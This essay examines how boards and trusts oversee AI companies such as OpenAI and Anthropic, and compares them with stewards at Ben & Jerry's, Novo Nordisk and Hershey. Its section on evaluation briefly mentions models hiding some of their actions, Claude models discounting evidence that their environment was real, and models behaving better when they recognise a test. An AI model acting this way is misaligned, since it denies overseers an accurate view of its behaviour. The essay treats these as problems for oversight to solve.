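Some gaps in a steward's knowledge have little to do with new technology. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also accused him of repeatedly giving them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, leaving them unable to tell how well those processes worked.

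Keach Hagey gave an example in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman told the board that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. The directors also heard by chance about Microsoft's unapproved test in India, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

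OpenAI disputed Toner's account. Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the reason for the dismissal. Taylor and Larry Summers then wrote in The Economist that they did not accept her claims. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

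The law firm's conclusion is about why the board acted, so it could be right even if the board was badly informed. The reply about ChatGPT is better, since a board doesn't need to hear about every new use of an existing model. But this one attracted an estimated 100 million people within about two months. A director with strong policy skill might have wanted to discuss what would happen if it became popular, even if she had no questions about the model.

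OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so the two accounts are hard to compare. If Toner's account is right, a more mature technology would have helped her very little, because anyone with the documents can count approvals.

### Notice, meetings and outside review

Advance notice is the least burdensome remedy. Anthropic's trustees already have a right to it for certain major board actions, but the 2023 article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance leaves it unclear whether a new model counts as one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 dealt with models more directly, requiring the chief executive and a senior safety officer to share their decisions about a model's safeguards, and the reports behind them, with the board and the trust before going ahead.

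A company can rewrite a policy like this, and Stelling and colleagues found that some safety commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Notice also has to come early enough to be useful. With two days' notice, a trustee can object but doesn't have time to get a test repeated.

Regular meetings let trustees ask follow-up questions. They also make silence harder to excuse, since an executive who knows about a problem but doesn't mention it in six meetings can't easily call that an oversight. But managers usually choose what to present, as the directors who heard nothing about India discovered. Trustees would learn more if they also met safety staff without the chief executive present.

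At Anthropic, the board's safety and risk committee is a natural place to report bad news. KSL reports that the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen. Neither is an AI researcher, so they need specialists to tell them what a test result means.

The trustees may be able to get such help at Anthropic's expense, because their agreement with the company lets them request resources as well as information. In principle, they could ask Anthropic to pay an outside laboratory to repeat an important test. *The Filing*, an unsigned blog post on thesythesis.ai, goes further and says that the trust can request external review of Anthropic's risk reports. The post is weak evidence, but the general right to resources might well cover such a request. A reviewer could ask which tests the report left out, or whether the model had recognised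 that it was being tested.

Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to reduce AI's risks. They reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, which it offered to selected organisations instead of the general public. This claim deserves little weight because such advice is private, and the trustees and executives who could confirm it all have some reason to make the trust look influential. Even if the claim is true, the trustees' advice made no difference if the managers already preferred a limited release, as they may have.

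Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. In future commentaries, the trustees could provide better evidence by reporting how many decisions the company changed after they objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this number is a better measure of control than how often someone stopped a project, because a good objection can make stopping the project unnecessary.

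### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will do this even if its rivals don't.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had received such access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

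The public therefore receives the findings after the company has seen them and removed what it is entitled to remove. A steward who relies on the public version could learn of a problem too late to act. Suppose an evaluator discovers, three weeks before a launch, that a model hides some of its actions, and the company obtains a six-week delay in publication, so the public reads the report three weeks after the launch. A steward who received the full version on the same day as the managers could still act before the launch.

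Anthropic's trustees could probably get unredacted reports through their right to information, but they would have to know there was something to ask for. It would be safer to send every unredacted report automatically to the trustees and, at OpenAI, to the Foundation's safety committee. Both could promise to keep trade secrets confidential, so the usual reasons for redaction would hardly apply.

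Evaluators need someone like a steward too. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Managers listen to a bank examiner partly because a regulator can act on the examiner's findings. METR has no regulator to act on its findings, but OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and the trust's directors could instruct Anthropic's executives to halt one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the evaluators would raise E without the steward having to learn machine learning.

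The steward would then depend on the evaluators. An evaluator that needs access to the company to do its work may hesitate to publish something that makes the company regret granting it. Having four assessors, as OpenAI does, should reduce this danger, but only if their work overlaps, because assessors who each examine a different part of the company can't contradict one another.

### What evaluation cannot supply

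Outside evaluation can replace part of what maturity provides, because a steward can learn how a model behaves under test without waiting years. Tests are much less informative about rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 test runs without failing, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures a day. A new model lacks the record of a product with billions of ordinary uses, which can rule out much lower failure rates.

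The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In the incidents Anthropic found, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Running the same test more times would not fix either problem.

Evaluators can estimate a risk, but someone else has to decide whether it is acceptable. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. If METR told Anthropic's trustees that a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the trustees would still have to choose the highest risk they would accept, and it would be better to choose it before a profitable model comes up for approval.

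Outsiders also lack time. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of understanding AI systems from the practice of building them faster than anyone can check them, which they regard as a choice. They want companies to publish how long they take to build and to check each system. If a company finishes a model every six weeks and one team needs eight weeks to examine each, the team falls two weeks further behind with every model. A second team would help, but some problems appear only after months of use. A steward with real control could make the company wait for the evaluators to catch up, which would also give outsiders more time to learn how each model behaves.

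## What do companies outside AI show about strong stewards?

Older companies show that a foundation can replace a whole board when the company covers its own costs and the foundation knows the business. They provide much less evidence that a steward can make a company give up profit to benefit the public. The best-known attempt, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, ended when the owner forced the stewards out.

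### The board that Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to support political causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and several larger companies wanted to buy it. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 after agreeing to an independent board that would protect the company's character. According to a court brief for the former directors, published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), Unilever had told its chief counsel to help create a governance structure that would set its bid apart.

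Fried and Reiter describe the terms. The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be dismissed only by their own majority. The board had three areas of responsibility:

- the social mission, which meant 11 listed priorities such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for cows;
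- the "essential integrity" of the brand, with a veto over how the chief executive licensed the trademark;
- charitable giving.

Unilever kept control of everything else, including the budget and, through the chief executive, the staff.

For two decades, Unilever and the independent directors settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected because closing it would harm the local economy, and that Unilever then kept it open. If so, a steward with limited powers changed an expensive business decision without a public fight.

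### The Israeli licence

Since the late 1980s, the businessman Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel. He also sold it in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In about 2014, activists began pressing Ben & Jerry's board to end those sales, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board could not change the company's website, because the staff who ran it answered to him, so it sent its own statement to NBC.

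Staying in Israel while leaving the occupied territory would have been difficult, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in both places under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, and a later amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Together, the promises were worth at least $25 million. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable in March 2024. The board sued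 again that November, alleging missed payments and censorship.

### What did the decision cost Unilever?

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period around Ben & Jerry's announcement, and they mention that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Ben & Jerry's made the announcement on Monday 19 July 2021, and the results came out that Thursday. The news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the loss appeared the same Thursday and attributed a fall of up to 6% to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall is $9 billion, and the results could explain nearly all of the loss.

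Gioino reports larger falls, of 8% in the first week and $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. If the results caused six of those eight percentage points, the licence decision could have caused at most the other two that week, or about $3 billion, and other news may account for some of that. The figures for later months are even harder to interpret, partly because Unilever's shares fell sharply in January 2022 when investors learned of its unsuccessful bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

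A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies on the two trading days between the announcement and the results. Fried and Reiter do not make that comparison. The decision may still have cost shareholders billions, but the $10 billion figure isn't good evidence of it.

The state divestments are easier to trace to the decision. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. Gioino puts the total divested at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value, and the sales took no money out of the company.

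Shareholders also sued Unilever, claiming it should have told them about the boycott sooner. A judge dismissed the case, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. The case was about disclosure, so its dismissal doesn't show how much the decision cost.

The ice cream dispute certainly cost Unilever's managers time and trouble. They faced lawsuits in two countries, letters from senators, and pressure from the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who urged the chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September. By then investors were also angry about the failed bid, so the dispute was at most one reason for his retirement.

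### How the owner emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum, and kept just under 20% of it. During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year term limit counted time already served, so Mittal and two other directors had to leave. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the board's eight members had left, and the other two had ties to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

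The former directors say this broke the 2000 agreement. Magnum replies that they had become ineligible and that it acted within its rights (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle*, 2026).

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. The independent directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf, but they cannot sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The judge's reason was that the 2000 agreement lists all the board's powers and does not include a right to sue for the company (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026).

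Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A spokesperson answered that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement requires. The new directors have worked on environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). That experience suits the board's duties, but the owner began the process that led to their appointment.

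The old foundation is running short of money. Ben & Jerry's gave it about $5 million a year until Unilever stopped the payments in 2025 in a dispute over an audit. In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

The dispute has also become personal, with unproven allegations on both sides. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) describes Mittal's claim that Unilever ran a campaign to vilify her and drive her out. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused her in September of abusive and discriminatory conduct.

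Fried and Reiter call these directors "fully insulated" because the owner had no agreed way to remove them. They acknowledge the bylaw changes but point out that the former directors are contesting them, and that for more than four years everyone acted as if the directors could not be removed. Still, Magnum cleared the board in only a few weeks. The 2000 agreement protected the directors' right to choose their successors, but it apparently did not stop the owner from trying to redefine who was eligible. It also left the directors unable to go to court in the company's name. A steward's lawyers should settle both points before a dispute arises.

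### Harm to investors and to the mission

Critics usually expect stewards to give way to people with money and so do too little. Fried and Reiter think stewards may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss a steward who goes wrong, and a company can't easily pay one for benefiting society because nobody can measure the benefit. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when stewards hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Their examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's dismissal of Altman.

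They recommend that companies let a large majority of investors end a steward's rights, as Anthropic does. They warn investors that a steward nobody can remove is a risk even after decades of calm, because successors may want different things. They tell regulators not to expect many companies to adopt strong stewards voluntarily. Fried told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic's arrangement if it works for 10 or 15 years.

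In their view, an override would rarely stop a steward from preventing a real catastrophe. Most investors would not strongly oppose a steward who was protecting humanity, and those who did might fear public anger or government action. This is plausible when everyone can see the danger, but less so when experts disagree about it.

The Ben & Jerry's case supports part of their argument. The directors wanted to stop selling the ice cream in the occupied territory, but it is now on sale there indefinitely. They seem to have misjudged what Unilever could do without them, which is a competence cost. Fried and Reiter also think the directors strayed from their mandate, because the company's charter calls its social mission "nonpartisan" and none of the 11 priorities concerned the conflict.

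However, the directors won promises of money for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter concede that making a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. The assessment should also include the Waterbury factory. A study of famous disputes will make stewards look worse than they are, because public failures get heavy press coverage and private agreements leave few records. Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

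The proposed remedy would not have worked for Ben & Jerry's either. Unilever owned all the shares, so it could have met the 85% shareholder threshold alone and ended the directors' rights whenever it chose. A clause sending disputes about the board's mandate to an arbitrator would have worked better, and might have settled whether the licence decision was within the board's powers before anyone announced it.

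### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ben & Jerry's was a tiny part of Unilever, but its directors could anger people who then stopped buying Unilever's other products, so the damage could exceed the value of the whole ice cream business. Unilever could limit the damage by selling the Israeli operation and later separating the ice cream brands. Investors in Anthropic or OpenAI have no larger parent company to protect, and they can't split off the part the steward controls, because the steward's powers cover the whole business.

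The ice cream directors also had less power than the AI stewards. They could object to a licence, but they could not replace the chief executive who carried out or rewrote their decisions. OpenAI's Foundation can replace every director of the business, and Anthropic's trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors. If Mittal's board had been able to appoint the chief executive, arranging the sale to Zinger would have been much harder for Unilever.

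The dispute was political. No test could show whether Ben & Jerry's should sell ice cream in a particular place, and customers held strong views on both sides. People also disagree about AI risk, but researchers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and a catastrophe would hurt investors too. A steward who delays a model may therefore find more allies among investors than Mittal did.

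The comparison holds up well on succession. The first independent directors came from the old company's board and caused no public trouble for years. A company's later stewards may read the same mission very differently from the first ones, and nobody can choose them in advance.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

A foundation with strong rights can act very quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes.

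On 21 October 2025 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would leave. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since the middle of 2024. The directors had offered to add new members while keeping some of the old ones, but the Foundation wanted a bigger and faster change. Shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates at a meeting on 14 November, and the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company too.

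The change at Novo Nordisk took 24 days, and there was no revolt like the one at OpenAI. The company had tens of thousands of employees, and no rival was offering to hire them all. Its drugs earned enough to pay for its research, so no investor could threaten to close it. Sørensen had been its chief executive from 2000 to 2016, so he knew the business at least as well as the people he replaced.

But the Foundation was trying to make the company more competitive. Fried and Reiter point out that it aims to give the business a stable basis and to fund medical research and other good causes, and it needs Novo Nordisk's dividends to fund them. Other shareholders might have disliked its methods, but they also wanted higher sales. The case is good evidence that formal control can be real control, but it shows hardly anything about what happens when a steward wants the company to earn less.

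### Hershey's abandoned sale

The American chocolate maker Hershey belongs partly to a charitable trust, which supports a school for children from poor families and holds about 80% of the company's votes. Fried and Reiter write that the trustees' only duty is to keep money flowing to the school, which makes them much like ordinary investors.

In July 2002 the trustees decided to sell Hershey, because they had more than half of the trust's wealth in one stock. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Residents of the company's home town in Pennsylvania feared for their jobs and protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, obtained a temporary court order against the sale. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, and the shares fell to about $65.

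The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied these price changes in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). After adjusting for market movements, they found that the share price rose more than 25% when the trustees announced the sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned it. They estimated that keeping the company cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust.

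The trustees had firm control over Hershey, but a public official, rather than its investors or managers, stopped them on behalf of a town that the trust did not exist to serve. This may have been good for the town, since share prices do not reflect the harm a closed factory does to its neighbours, but it was probably bad for the school. OpenAI's Foundation also answers to attorneys general, and Hershey shows that an official who supervises a charity may have to please voters the charity does not serve.

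The table compares how much each company depended on others at the time of its dispute.

| | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Hershey, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money | High: one parent owned it and controlled its budget | Low: drug sales paid for research and dividends | Low: it was an established, profitable company |
| Key people | High: the board needed a chief executive whom Unilever appointed | Low: it had already replaced its chief executive that year | Low: no founder or team was essential |
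| A single supplier | High in Israel, where one licensee made and sold the product | Low: it made its main drug ingredients itself | Low: it could buy cocoa from many sellers |
| The steward's knowledge of the business | Good at first, but later directors misjudged Unilever's options | Very good: the Foundation's chair had run the company | Mixed: the trustees mainly oversaw a school and its investments |

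### Studies of foundation-owned companies

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies for decades.

In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange. Those majority-owned by foundations did at least as well as the others on share returns, accounting profits and market value. The result surprised many economists, who expected a company to suffer if nobody in control could get rich from its success.

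*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than comparable companies. Low debt fits Weiss's condition about outside money, because a company that owes little has fewer lenders to satisfy in a bad year.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, also studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies were more profitable when there was more "managerial distance" between them and their foundations, for example when different people sat on the two boards. Novo Nordisk reduced that distance in 2025 by giving the company's and foundation's boards the same chair. The study didn't measure safety, but it gives another reason for concern about the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's Foundation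 and its business.

These results may partly reflect which companies founders give to foundations. A founder seldom sets up a foundation to own a failing business. Suppose the owners of the 20 strongest companies out of 100 give them to foundations. Forty years later, 12 of those 20 have survived, along with 8 of the other 80. The survival rates are 60% and 10%, but the 20 stronger companies might have survived at the same rate without foundations. Researchers can compare companies of similar size and industry, but they can't easily measure how promising each one was when its founder gave it away.

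Unlike Anthropic's trust, most of these foundations also own a large part of the company. A foundation that depends on dividends has a financial incentive to watch managers closely, and also to allow a profitable but harmful product. Anthropic's trustees have neither incentive. OpenAI's Foundation, which owns 26% of the business, is closer to Novo Nordisk's.

In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish between companies that a nonprofit controls for income, such as Hershey, and companies that it controls so that they serve a social purpose, such as OpenAI. Good financial results at companies like Hershey are weak evidence that a steward at OpenAI could turn down a lucrative product.

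Some companies separate control from money almost completely. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no votes, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. In 2022, the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the other shares to a nonprofit. Fried and Reiter note that neither company has outside investors. Their stewards can accept lower profits without persuading anyone to put in more money, but the developers of the largest AI models have so far been unable to grow without raising money from investors.
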